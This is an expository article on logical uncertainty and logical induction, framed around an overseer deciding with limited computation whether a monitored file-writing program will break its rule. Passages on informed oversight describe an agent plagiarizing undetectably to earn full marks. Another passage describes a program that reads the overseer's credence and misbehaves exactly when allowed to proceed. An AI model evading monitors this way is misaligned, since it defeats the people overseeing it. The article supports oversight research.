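# Reasoning under logical uncertainty for AI oversight with limited computation

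## Why an overseer needs credences about a program it can read

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. Someone who knows how to compute π but has not worked out its 87,653rd digit is logically uncertain about that digit, and could settle it by calculation without observing anything new. The subject overlaps with probability theory, mathematical logic and computer science, and philosophers and statisticians have written about it since at least 1950. It matters for AI because an overseer (the person or system that must judge a program's behaviour with a fixed amount of computation) can have a program's complete code, or a neural network's complete weights, and still lack the computing time to determine what the program will do. In the meantime, the overseer can have a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1.

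Take a program that files documents. Each request to it is a text of up to 1,000 bytes, and the program must obey one rule: never write outside the assigned directory. The overseer can read all of this monitored program's code. Before each run the overseer may let it proceed or hold it for review. A hold costs 1 and a violation that gets through costs 1,000, so a hold pays once the chance of a violation passes about 1 in 1,000. There are roughly 10^2408 possible requests, far too many to test, and a long calculation in the code determines where each file goes. The overseer has looked for a proof that the calculation always picks a safe location and has not found one. (A real operating system could simply block such writes. Suppose this one cannot; a rule like "never mislead the user" has no such switch.)

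Three claims about this program are easy to confuse. The first is that the program will write outside the directory on one particular input. The second is about the violation rate, which is the share of runs, over a stated distribution of inputs, on which the program breaks the rule. The third is that no run ever breaks the rule. Suppose exactly one of the 10^2408 requests triggers a bad write. The third claim is then false, but the violation rate over uniformly random requests is practically zero, and random testing will not find the bad request. An overseer who relied on the rate loses 1,000 when somebody sends that request. If the sender found it by reading the code, a uniform distribution was the wrong one to use for the rate.

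The overseer's uncertainty can come from two sources. The overseer doesn't know what tomorrow's request will be, and thinking harder won't reveal it. The overseer may have today's request and the code, yet not know the outcome because nobody has done the computation. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) call the first kind of uncertainty empirical and the second logical, and point out that most practical situations mix them. Bayes' theorem gives a principled way to learn from observations, but is much less useful for learning by calculation.

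### Undecided is not undecidable

An undecided property is a claim about a program that the overseer has so far neither proved nor refuted. "Undecidable" instead describes a class of questions that no single algorithm answers correctly in every case. A single yes-or-no question is always decidable in this sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. An undecided claim can later be decided. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a conjecture with plenty of evidence and no proof. According to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), Levent Alpöge announced a formally verified proof on 20 November 2026.

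The classic undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm solves it. Suppose a checker existed that always finished and was always right. We could then write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses the checker to predict whether that program stops when given its own code as input. G loops forever if the checker predicts that the program stops, and stops otherwise. If we run G on its own code, whatever the checker predicts about G is wrong, so no such checker exists.

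Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. He proved that if some programs have a given property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) notes that the theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's description, such as having at most 100 states, which are decidable. An overseer can therefore always find out whether the filing program's code contains a write command, but it is harder to find out whether the program ever uses that command on the wrong directory.

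### The impossibility argument and the reply

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) use these results to argue against safe oversight. Their construction applies directly to the directory rule. For any program T and input I, one can write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then writes one file outside the directory. The new program breaks the rule exactly when T stops on I. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program breaks the rule would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To extend the argument to AI, they assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Containing such a machine would then require the impossible algorithm.

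Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts the theorem but disputes what follows from it. The theorem shows that no single procedure can judge all programs, but an overseer has a particular program to judge. Similarly, no algorithm can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence would execute arbitrary subroutines, because engineers could build a very capable system that does not.

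CSER is right on the logic, and a recent proof illustrates why. Alfonseca and colleagues had pointed to five-state Turing machines, which are tiny examples of the standard mathematical model of a computer. About 40 of these were believed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since settled the five-state case. Although the halting problem is undecidable in general, the paper's proof, checked with the Coq proof assistant, enumerates 181,385,789 machines and determines whether each one halts. The longest-running machine that halts takes 47,176,870 steps.

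But these answers can take a long time to get. The value was conjectured in 1990, and a large online collaboration needed two years to prove it, for machines far simpler than anything an overseer would care about. CSER's reply removes the worry that an overseer could never get an answer, but the answer may still come too late for its decision. CSER also remarks that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. That may be so, but a program can much more easily be unpredictable in practice. Nobody designed the five-state machines that were hardest to settle to be difficult; they turned up in a list of all the small ones.

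Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a short, easily read program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. No counterexample is known below 4 × 10^18, so the program passes every feasible test, but the conjecture was still open in November 2026. Running a program for long enough will prove that it breaks a "never" rule if it does, but no amount of watching can prove that it never will. Pérez-Acle agrees with CSER about how common this problem is, since in simulations on 2.2 million random programs the obstruction appeared to be adversarial rather than typical.

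A machine with finite memory must eventually stop or repeat itself, so an overseer could in principle run it until one or the other happens, but this is rarely practical. A machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible configurations, which is about 10^2408 for just 1,000 bytes. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is right about every such program must take on the order of 2^m steps on some of them. Putting a time limit on runs doesn't help, because an always-correct check is still about as slow as the run itself in the worst case. Gumbau Mezquita adds that a guarantee covering all finite configurations at once is again undecidable, by a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot. That matters for a system that rewrites itself, but for an overseer with one fixed program, the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

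A checker can be fast and never wrong if it may decline to answer. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes tools of this kind, each of which specialises in one pattern of endless running and outputs HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. The filing program's overseer must decide what to do when the answer is UNKNOWN. Holding every such run incurs a loss of 1 each time, perhaps forever. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate answers are possible, with an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. But Pérez-Acle shows that a randomised checker that was right with probability at least 2/3 on every program could be converted into an ordinary algorithm that is always right, and no such algorithm exists. A small error rate can therefore hold only on average over some population of programs or runs, not for each one.

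### Why ordinary probability theory fails here

The obvious move is to put a probability on UNKNOWN. What would make it a good one?

A credence can be read as a price. An overseer with credence 0.6 in a claim will pay 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. If the overseer gives 0.6 to "this run writes outside the directory" and 0.5 to "this run does not", a bettor can sell it both tickets for 1.10. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the overseer loses 0.10 whatever the program does. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and an overseer is exposed to one exactly when its credences are incoherent, meaning that they violate the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books, in works of 1931 and 1937, to argue that credences should be coherent.

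The trouble comes from the law that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, because B is true whenever A is. Any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2", implies every theorem. So a coherent reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of every theorem. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

If the filing program, with its code and request fixed, writes outside the directory at its billionth step, the record of those billion steps is a proof that it does. The claim is then a theorem, and coherence requires the overseer to give it credence 1 before computing anything. If the run finishes without such a write, coherence requires credence 0. A credence of 0.002 is incoherent in either case, although it may be the most sensible one for an overseer with one minute of computing. Updating by Bayes' theorem can't correct this, because no evidence moves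 a probability that starts at 0 or 1.

The demand is unreasonable because a bettor can exploit the overseer's credence of 0.002 only by knowing how the run comes out, and finding that out takes a billion steps, more than the overseer can run. Only someone with more computing power can be certain that the overseer will lose the bet. Garrabrant and colleagues' logical induction therefore weakens the Dutch book test to count only betting strategies that can be computed efficiently.

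Coherence would not be enough in any case. An overseer's credences should also be calibrated: of the claims that get 30%, about 30% should turn out true. But an overseer can be calibrated without distinguishing risky runs from safe ones. Suppose 2 of 1,000 runs will break the rule. An overseer who gives every run 0.2% is perfectly calibrated but, with the losses assumed in the example, should hold all 1,000 runs, for a total loss of 1,000. Another overseer identifies 100 runs that include both violations, gives each of those 2%, and gives the rest 0. This overseer is just as well calibrated, and the total loss is only 100.

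### Early attempts to relax coherence

The British statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. On his view, a logical relation between two claims constrains a person's credences once the person has noticed it, so probabilities can change through thought alone. In 1967 Ian Hacking reworked the idea by replacing logical possibility with possibility for a given person. In his version, something stays possible for a person until they know it to be false, and knowing the premises of an argument does not count as knowing its conclusion. Haim Gaifman, in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), applied the laws of probability only to a limited set of sentences that the reasoner is considering, with limited means of deduction among them.

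All three let the overseer assign 0.002, but they would also allow 0.9. Garrabrant and colleagues raise this objection to the general approach of suspending a constraint until somebody proves the implication, because it leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof. Requiring only that credences become coherent eventually doesn't help either. A reasoner could meet that requirement while giving 100% to both "the program outputs 0 on input 7" and "the program outputs 1 on input 7" until it runs the program.

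*Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) restates a proposal to treat incoherence as a matter of degree. It takes up the statistician Leonard Savage's challenge to represent uncertainty in a way that lets a person learn from mere thinking or computing. It uses the rate of incoherence, which compares a bettor's guaranteed loss with the size of the bets. In the two-ticket example, the sure loss is 0.10 on tickets with a face value of 2, a rate of 0.05 when scaled by face value. This rate is useful when the overseer can see that its credences conflict. For a lone credence of 0.002 about a known request, the sure loss on a ticket is 0.002 if the run turns out clean and 0.998 if it does not, and the overseer cannot tell which without finishing the computation.

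Seidenfeld and colleagues also list an older strategy, Good's "Statistician's Stooge", in which an assistant withholds part of the evidence from the reasoner. A reasoner who is told only that the question concerns some digit of π, and not which digit, can coherently give 10% to its being a 7. An overseer can do the same by setting aside the actual request, treating the run as a random draw, and using the overall violation rate as its credence that this run will violate. Often the overseer has no other option, but this breaks the principle that one should use all one's evidence, and the discarded request may be what distinguishes the dangerous run.

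### How the question entered AI safety

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, included logical uncertainty in the technical research agenda it published in 2014. MIRI was interested in it as a foundational problem, because a theory of how a reliable artificial agent should reason has to cover agents that cannot finish every relevant computation, and standard probability theory assumes that they can. MIRI published *Logical Induction* two years later.

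AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's informed oversight problem arises in training. An overseer trains an agent by scoring its actions, but the agent may have information about an action that the overseer lacks. In one of his examples, the agent plagiarizes a story. The agent needs only one book to copy from, but the overseer may have to search every book to detect the copying, so even an overseer more capable than the agent can give the stolen story full marks. A natural remedy is to give the overseer access to the agent's internal workings, but the overseer then has the same problem as with the filing program, because it can read everything but doesn't have time to work out what it implies.

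*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes making the penalty for a forbidden action proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability that the overseer catches it. An action the agent knows to be forbidden then has negative expected reward, even when detection is unlikely. An agent that gains 1 from cheating and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being caught would need a penalty above 10,000. The overseer still has to know p, and for a kind of violation that has never turned up, it has to estimate p from the code.

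## How a logical inductor assigns credences

Logical induction is a method, at least in principle, for assigning probabilities to statements that an agent has neither proved nor disproved. A logical inductor is a sequence of credences that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit for unlimited profit at limited risk. Garrabrant and colleagues proved in 2016 that an algorithm can produce one, and that many other good properties follow from this requirement alone. They did not intend the algorithm for practical use, and they compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's theory exactly, but its basic idea of combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones is now common in machine learning. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents logical induction as an answer to how an agent should assign these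 probabilities.

### Two precursors

Members of the same group had already solved parts of the problem, including how to assign credences to claims that look random. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) ask how likely it is that a certain number begins with a 1. The number is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit. But it is a power of 3, and about 30.1% of powers of 3 begin with a 1, so 0.301 is the sensible credence.

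More generally, a sequence of claims is an irreducible pattern with probability p if no fast program can pick out a subsequence in which the share of true claims differs from p by more than chance would allow. The paper's algorithm looks for a simple class that contains the claim and checks whether any subclass has a noticeably different frequency of true claims. For the filing program, it might start with all requests that contain a relative path, find that 0.2% of the ones it has settled led to a bad write, and then look for a quickly recognisable subset with a higher rate. The algorithm's credences approach p on every irreducible pattern, but it is not designed to make them obey the laws of probability in the limit.

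Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, work on the logical relations between claims instead. They impose three conditions on a reasoner that computes for longer and longer. Its credence in a contradiction must approach 0. If a fast program lists claims that each provably imply the next, the credences along the list must converge. And if a fast program lists triples of claims of which exactly one is provably true, the three credences must approach a sum of 1, however long the proofs are. For example, if each triple consists of a theorem and two copies of a contradiction, the contradictions get credences near 0, so the theorem must get a credence near 1, even if its proof is far out of reach. But the conditions don't tie credences to frequencies, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede that a reasoner who meets them will probably miss some patterns that a fast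 program could find.

Logical induction handles both kinds of case. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve requirements for a reasoner with limited computation, most of them from earlier literature. They designed logical inductors to meet only two of these requirements, that an algorithm can compute the credences and that nobody can run a Dutch book against them in practice, and the other ten follow from those two.

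### The market

The construction treats credences as prices in a market that opens once a day, with more computing time available each day. A deductive process supplies the proved sentences. It is a computable sequence of finite sets D_1, D_2, D_3, and so on, where D_n contains every sentence proved by day n, so each set contains the one before. In the standard example, D_n is the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that have a proof of at most n characters. Peano arithmetic can describe computer programs, so the process eventually proves the outcome of every program run that finishes.

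On day n, every sentence φ has a price P_n(φ), a fraction between 0 and 1 that serves as the market's credence in φ. Shares in φ pay out like the betting tickets described earlier.

A trader is an algorithm that produces a trading strategy for each day. The strategy lists some sentences and gives a formula for each, which turns the prices so far, including today's, into a number of shares to buy or sell. A trader is efficient if it produces its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n (n² or n³ steps, say, but not 2^n). The formulas must be continuous, so that a small change in price causes only a small change in the number of shares traded. For example, a trader can gradually reduce its purchases as a price approaches 0.6, but it can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.6.

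Traders don't have to know anything about the monitored program. If the prices of a claim and its negation add up to more than 1, as in the earlier two-ticket example, a trader can profit by selling both. Garrabrant and colleagues think one of the main reasons the method works is that each trader only has to spot one kind of mistake in the prices and doesn't have to predict anything itself.

Before anyone knows which claims are true, the construction values a trader's shares in every world that is still possible. A world labels every sentence true or false, consistently with "and", "or" and "not". It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D_n true. Suppose the process has proved that the program writes outside its directory on request A or on request B, but not which. Every plausible world then makes at least one of these two claims true. If their prices are 0.20 and 0.30, a trader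 can buy ten shares of each for a total of 5, and together the shares are worth at least 10 in every plausible world. That profit counts at once, although neither run has finished. Garrabrant and colleagues' version of this example uses two sentences that Peano arithmetic can never settle, and the profit still counts.

In a simpler market that paid out only when a proof appeared, prices would measure how likely it is that a proof exists, as *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains. The prices of a sentence and its negation ought to add up to 1, but in this market both should fall to 0 if neither has a proof.

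A trader exploits the market if its total worth W(T_1 + … + T_n), taken over all days n and all worlds W plausible on day n, is bounded below but not above, where T_i is its trade on day i. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) describes this criterion as a weak "no Dutch book" condition, since a bookmaker may still win a limited amount from a logical inductor.

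### A price that cannot stay at 0.5

Suppose a program f outputs 0 on every input, but so slowly that the deductive process settles claim n, "f outputs 0 on input n", only on day 2^n. Suppose also that the price of claim n stays at 0.5 until then.

A trader that buys one share of a new claim every day does not exploit the market, even though every share will eventually be worth 1 and the trader will gain 0.5 on each. By day 1,024 it has spent 512, and the process has settled only 10 of its claims. D_1024 does not rule out a world in which the other 1,014 claims are false, and in that world the trader is down 502. By day 2^20 it could be down more than 524,000, and the possible loss keeps growing without limit.

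The criterion would be useless without the condition on losses, though the condition may seem harsh on this trader, who never actually loses. Almost anyone would otherwise count as exploiting the market, because even someone who buys a doubtful claim every day at a fair price is very rich in the world where all the claims turn out to be true.

Buying every day works if the delay is fixed. If the process settles every claim 100 days after the purchase, the trader never has more than about 100 unsettled shares and never risks more than about 50.

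When the delays grow, the trader can hold one unsettled share at a time. It buys claim 1 on day 1 and waits until day 2, when the process settles it. Then it buys claim 2 and waits until day 4, buys claim 4 and waits until day 16, buys claim 16 and waits until day 65,536, and so on. It is never down by more than 0.5, and it gains 0.5 with every claim that the process settles, so its worth grows without limit. This trader exploits the market, which means that a logical inductor's price can't stay at 0.5. It can't keep coming back to 0.5 for new claims either, because the trader could wait for those days. (How soon the price must rise is another matter. The trader's fifth share pays out on day 2^65,536.)

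The trader also needs a quick way to find out when its share has paid off, because checking what the process has proved can be slow. In Garrabrant and colleagues' proof, the trader spends a limited number of steps each day re-checking what the process had proved by earlier days. It may notice late that a claim has been settled, but it never mistakes an unsettled claim for a settled one or gets the result wrong. Because its orders must vary continuously with price, it could buy a whole share at prices up to 0.5, less at higher prices, and nothing from 0.6 upward.

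### The algorithm

So far this only shows that some prices fail. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that computes prices none of the traders can exploit, which proves that such prices exist. Their existence isn't obvious, because there are infinitely many traders and all of them react to the prices. The algorithm's three parts are called Budgeter, TradingFirm and MarketMaker.

The algorithm needs a list of all efficient traders. No algorithm can determine in general which programs run in polynomial time, so the list pairs every program with every polynomial, and the algorithm stops each program once it has used the time allowed by the paired polynomial. A program that doesn't return a valid strategy in time makes no trades that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list.

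Budgeter takes a trader and a budget b, and prevents the trader from ever being down by more than b in any plausible world. Let V be the trader's worth so far in a given world, and L the amount today's order would lose there. The trader can lose at most b + V more in that world, so Budgeter scales the order by 1/max(1, L/(b + V)). It computes this factor for every plausible world and uses the smallest. Suppose a trader with a budget of 1 is down 0.7 in some world and places an order that would lose another 0.6 there. It can lose only 0.3 more, so Budgeter halves the order. A trader that has used up its budget in some plausible world stops trading permanently.

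Budgeter does not change the trades of a trader that would have stayed within its budget anyway. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses by definition, so a large enough budget leaves its trades unchanged.

Nobody knows in advance which traders are good or how large a budget they need, so TradingFirm combines all of them, each with every possible whole-number budget, into one trader. It gives trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(-k-b), so trader 3 with a budget of 2 has its orders multiplied by 1/32. Trader k with budget b then contributes a loss of at most b × 2^(-k-b). These bounds sum to 2 over all k and b, so the firm's net loss never exceeds 2. The firm can compute its orders even though it combines infinitely many terms, because trader k only joins on day k and because raising a budget beyond a certain size doesn't change the trader's orders.

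MarketMaker then sets the prices. It receives the firm's strategy for the day, which specifies what the firm would buy or sell at any prices, and searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist, which can be shown with a rule for adjusting a trial set of prices. The rule adds to each sentence's price the number of shares the firm would buy, or subtracts the number it would sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. The firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, so the rule is continuous. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a cube of any dimension to itself leaves at least one point unmoved, so the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm pays 1 for any share it buys, since otherwise the rule would have raised the price, and it similarly gets 0 for any share it sells. A share is never worth more than 1 or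 less than 0, so the firm gains nothing in any world.

For example, if the firm would buy 0.7 − p shares of a claim at price p, the stable price is 0.7, where the firm buys none. If it would buy 2 − p shares, the price goes to 1, and the firm buys one share, on which it can't profit.

The exact prices may be irrational numbers, which can't be written exactly as fractions, so MarketMaker tries sets of fractions until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 2^(-n) on day n in any world. The search must end because the firm's orders change continuously with prices, so any fractions close enough to the exact prices work. Each check is also finite because the firm trades only finitely many sentences a day, but 100 sentences can require checking 2^100 combinations of true and false.

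To prove that these prices meet the criterion, suppose an efficient trader exploited them. It is trader k on the list for some k, and some budget b is large enough that it never restricts the trader's trades. The firm includes this trader with weight 2^(-k-b), and the rest of the firm can lose at most 2, so the firm's possible gains, like the trader's, would have no limit. But MarketMaker keeps the firm's total gain in any world below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. So no efficient trader exploits the prices.

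The budgets also make the prices respond to experience. In the example with program f, the price of new claims could stay at 0.5 for a while if other traders in the firm sold what our trader bought. But the sellers lose 0.5 per share whenever the process settles a claim, so they run out of money. Then nothing offsets the purchases, and the price has to rise until the buyer stops.

Continuity also helps with programs that react to their overseer. Suppose a program can read the overseer's current credence that it will break the rule, and breaks it exactly when that credence is below 0.5. A trader would profit by buying at every price below 0.5 and selling at every other price, but if it could do this, no price would balance its orders. Because orders must vary continuously with price, some price always balances them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that on an efficiently computable sequence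 of such claims, the credence converges to the program's threshold, so closely that efficient traders can't tell which side of the threshold it is on. This may not help an overseer much. If the overseer lets the program proceed only when the credence is below 0.001, and the program's threshold is also 0.001, the program misbehaves exactly when it is allowed to proceed, and the credence converges to the value at which the overseer is indifferent.

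### Predicting violations before the runs finish

Each sentence's price converges as the days pass, because otherwise a trader could forever buy low and sell high. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. But an overseer needs good credences before the answer is known, and most of the useful theorems are about these earlier credences. They apply to efficiently generated sequences of claims, meaning that an algorithm can write down claim n in time polynomial in n, though checking the claim can be very slow. All of the theorems assume that the axioms behind the deductive process are consistent.

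For the filing program, claim n is that the program writes outside its directory on request n, where a fixed algorithm supplies the requests. There are only finitely many requests of up to 1,000 bytes, so this assumes a version of the program that accepts requests of any length. Real users' requests don't come from a fixed algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the same framework could handle observations and logic together, but leave this for later work.

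The provability induction theorem generalises the example with program f. If every claim in an efficiently generated sequence is a theorem, the price of claim n on day n approaches 1, and if every claim is refutable, it approaches 0. This holds however long the proofs are, and even if no single proof covers the whole sequence. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a slow program that only ever outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no proof establishes this for all inputs at once. Running the program on any one input would prove the claim for that input, so every claim in the sequence is a theorem. The inductor's credence on day n that the program outputs one of these three values on input n therefore approaches 1, even if the run would take vastly longer to finish.

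Similarly, if the filing program never breaks the rule on the listed requests, the credence in a violation on request n approaches 0 as n grows, well before anyone could finish the run. Because this result only describes the limit, the credences can still be wrong on any finite number of requests.

The inductor also learns how claims constrain each other. The sum of its credences in "outputs 0", "outputs 1" and "outputs 2" approaches 1 even if nobody can predict which output will occur. If an error in some helper routine always leads to a bad write, the inductor's credence in a bad write on request n will eventually be at least about as high as its credence in the error.

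Often the violations follow no pattern that an efficient algorithm can find, so the theorem on learning pseudorandom frequencies applies. It covers efficiently generated sequences in which every claim is provable or refutable. Such a sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if the share of true claims approaches p in every infinite subsequence that an efficient algorithm can select, even if the selection depends continuously on the market's prices. The price of claim n on day n then approaches p. If the price stayed below p, a trader could profit by buying repeatedly, because a share p of the claims would turn out to be true.

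Suppose 0.2% of requests lead to a violation and no efficient test does better than chance at picking them out. The credence approaches 0.002, and the overseer should hold every run. Now suppose an efficient test flags a tenth of the requests, including all the violations. The sequence is no longer pseudorandom with frequency 0.002, but a stronger version of the theorem allows the frequency to vary from claim to claim. The credence then approaches 0.02 on flagged requests and 0 on the rest, provided no efficient test can narrow down the violations any further. These are the credences that reduced the overseer's loss from 1,000 to 100 in the earlier example. Nobody has to build the test into the inductor, because every efficient test is already used by some trader on the list.

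In the discussion below Yuan's article, Benson-Tilsen argues that a logical inductor will learn analogies. If an efficient algorithm pairs hard claims about one kind of object with hard claims about another, and the paired claims usually have the same truth value, their prices will end up close together unless the inductor has found a better basis for pricing them. An overseer could hope to use this to transfer experience with an old version of the filing program to a new one. Mike Shulman replied that he wasn't sure many analogies in practice could be written as such paired lists.

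### Calibration and bias

The calibration results describe how often claims with a given range of prices are true. They again require an efficiently generated sequence of claims that are all provable or refutable. Suppose the price of the day's claim lies between a and b on infinitely many days. If the share of true claims on those days converges, its limit is between a and b. If it doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often. (In the exact statement, days count for less when the price is close to a or b.) So if an overseer looks at all the requests with a credence of about 2%, and the share of violations among them converges, it converges to about 2%.

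Calibration alone is a weak property, because a forecaster can fake it by giving 80% to some claims that are certainly true to make up for other bad forecasts. Unbiasedness is stronger. It concerns the average difference between a claim's credence and its truth value (1 or 0), over any infinite selection of claims that an efficient algorithm can make, possibly using the credences themselves. If this average converges, it converges to 0, and if not, it still keeps returning to values near 0. If the average converges, an overseer with such credences would not, for instance, keep underestimating the probability of violations on requests in a particular format.

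The share of claims that turn out true may never settle near the credence assigned to them, even when that credence is right. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence in which claim 1 stands alone, the next 10 claims are all true or all false together, then the next 100, then the next 1,000, and so on. An unpredictable digit of π determines whether each block is true, so the right credence for each claim is 0.5. But by claim 1,111, at least 90% of the claims so far have been true or at least 90% have been false, and the share keeps swinging as the blocks grow. A monitored program could behave like this if one slow calculation determined how it treats a whole batch of requests. Its overseer could have the best available credences and still appear badly calibrated most of the time.

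The bias does converge to 0 with good feedback, which requires the selected claims to be sparse enough that a polynomial-time algorithm can determine whether each one is true before the next comes up. An overseer who wants this guarantee for audited runs would have to finish each audit before stating a credence about the next.

### Programs that may run forever

A logical inductor can't solve the halting problem, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove three results that come fairly close for an overseer's purposes, all about efficiently generated sequences of programs, each with an input. If all the programs halt, the price on day n of "program n halts on its input" approaches 1, no matter how long the programs run. If all of them provably run forever, that price approaches 0. If all of them run forever but the axioms are too weak to prove it, the price on day n of "program n halts on its input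 within g(n) steps" still approaches 0 for any computable function g, so the inductor stops expecting the programs to halt any time soon. These results don't contradict Turing's theorem, because they require the inductor to be right only in the limit, on sequences whose programs all behave alike.

Pérez-Acle's program performs a forbidden action if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. The third result applies if we count the forbidden action as halting and let every program in the sequence be this one. If the conjecture is true, the credence that the program performs the action within 2^n steps approaches 0, even if nobody can ever prove the conjecture. The same holds for any other computable time horizon. That may be enough for an overseer who knows when it will switch the program off.

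The credence that the program will *ever* perform the action can behave differently because of a theorem about single claims called non-dogmatism. If the axioms can't refute a claim, its price converges to a value above 0, and if they can't prove it, to a value below 1. The proof uses a trader with a total of 1 to spend. It buys one share when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. If the price converged to 0, the trader would accumulate an unlimited number of shares for a total of at most 1. Since the axioms never refute the claim, there would always be a plausible world in which each of those shares is worth 1, so the trader would exploit the market.

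If a program never breaks its rule but the axioms can't prove that, a logical inductor's credence in an eventual violation converges to a value above 0. This limit may be very small. The theorem guarantees only that it is at least a constant times 2^(-κ), where κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the claim, so the overseer can't use the theorem to determine whether the limit is above or below 0.001. The theorem also applies only to the limit, and on any given day a logical inductor can have a credence of exactly 0 or 1 in an unproved claim. For a single run that finishes, the axioms can prove the outcome, so the credence converges to 0 or 1.

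### Trust in later credences

An overseer may want to know how much to rely on the answer it would get by computing for longer. Let g(n) be a day after day n, where g is computable in time polynomial in g(n). Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, on an efficiently generated sequence of claims, the difference between the price of claim n on day n and the inductor's expectation, that same day, of its price on day g(n) approaches 0 as n grows. If today's credence in a violation is 0.002, and further computing will change it to either 0.02 or 0, the inductor should give a chance of about 10% to the change to 0.02.

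The self-trust theorem goes further. Roughly, if the inductor supposes that its later credence in a claim will be above p, its credence in the claim under that supposition is already at least about p. The exact statement is

E_n[1(φ_n) × I] ≳ p_n × E_n[I],

where E_n is the expectation on day n, 1(φ_n) is 1 if claim n is true and 0 otherwise, and ≳ means "at least, up to an error that vanishes as n grows". I is 1 if the price on day g(n) is clearly above p_n and 0 if it isn't above p_n, with a continuous ramp in between. The ramp is there because of self-referential claims. If claim n is "the price of this claim on day g(n) will be below 0.5", then learning that the later price is exactly 0.5 refutes the claim, and the inductor would be wrong to adopt 0.5 as its credence.

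For more ordinary claims, the theorem means that the inductor defers to its own longer computations. If the filing program's overseer learned today that its credence in a violation on some request will be above 0.001 next week, it should hold that run now.

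## What can be guaranteed when time is finite

The theorems about logical inductors describe what happens eventually, but the filing program's overseer has to decide about each request before it runs. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable formula limits how long a logical inductor takes to become confident in a theorem, and that its credences before any fixed date can be anything. Outcome indistinguishability, one of the other standards proposed for reasoners with limited computation, gives a guarantee after a fixed number of steps.

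### No computable limit on the wait

If a statement is provable, a logical inductor's credence in it converges to 1. Suppose the overseer had a formula f for how long this takes, so that for every provable statement φ and every margin ε, the credence in φ stays above 1 − ε after day f(φ, ε). Then if φ is the claim that the filing program never breaks its rule, and the credence in φ were still 0.9 after day f(φ, 0.05), the overseer could conclude that φ has no proof.

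Garrabrant and colleagues show that no computable f can do this, because anyone who had one could run two searches side by side to determine whether any given statement φ is provable. The proof search goes through all possible proofs, looking for one of φ. The price search computes the inductor's credences, looking for a whole number b and a day n, later than f(φ, 1/b), on which the credence in φ is at most 1 − 1/b.

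If φ is provable, the proof search succeeds and the price search never does, because f guarantees that no such day exists. If φ is not provable, the proof search runs forever. But by non-dogmatism the credence in φ converges to a value below 1, so for some b it eventually stays below 1 − 1/b, and the price search succeeds. Exactly one search ends in each case, so running both would decide whether φ is provable. No algorithm can do that for a theory like Peano arithmetic, since it would also solve the halting problem.

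The proof rules out only a single formula for all statements. Narrower classes of claims could still have limits, such as claims about runs with a known maximum length, although the overseer could settle those by waiting for the run to finish.

### Credences before a fixed date can be anything

A logical inductor is still a logical inductor after any change to its credences on finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues call this closure under finite perturbations, and give the example of setting every credence to 0 on the 23rd day.

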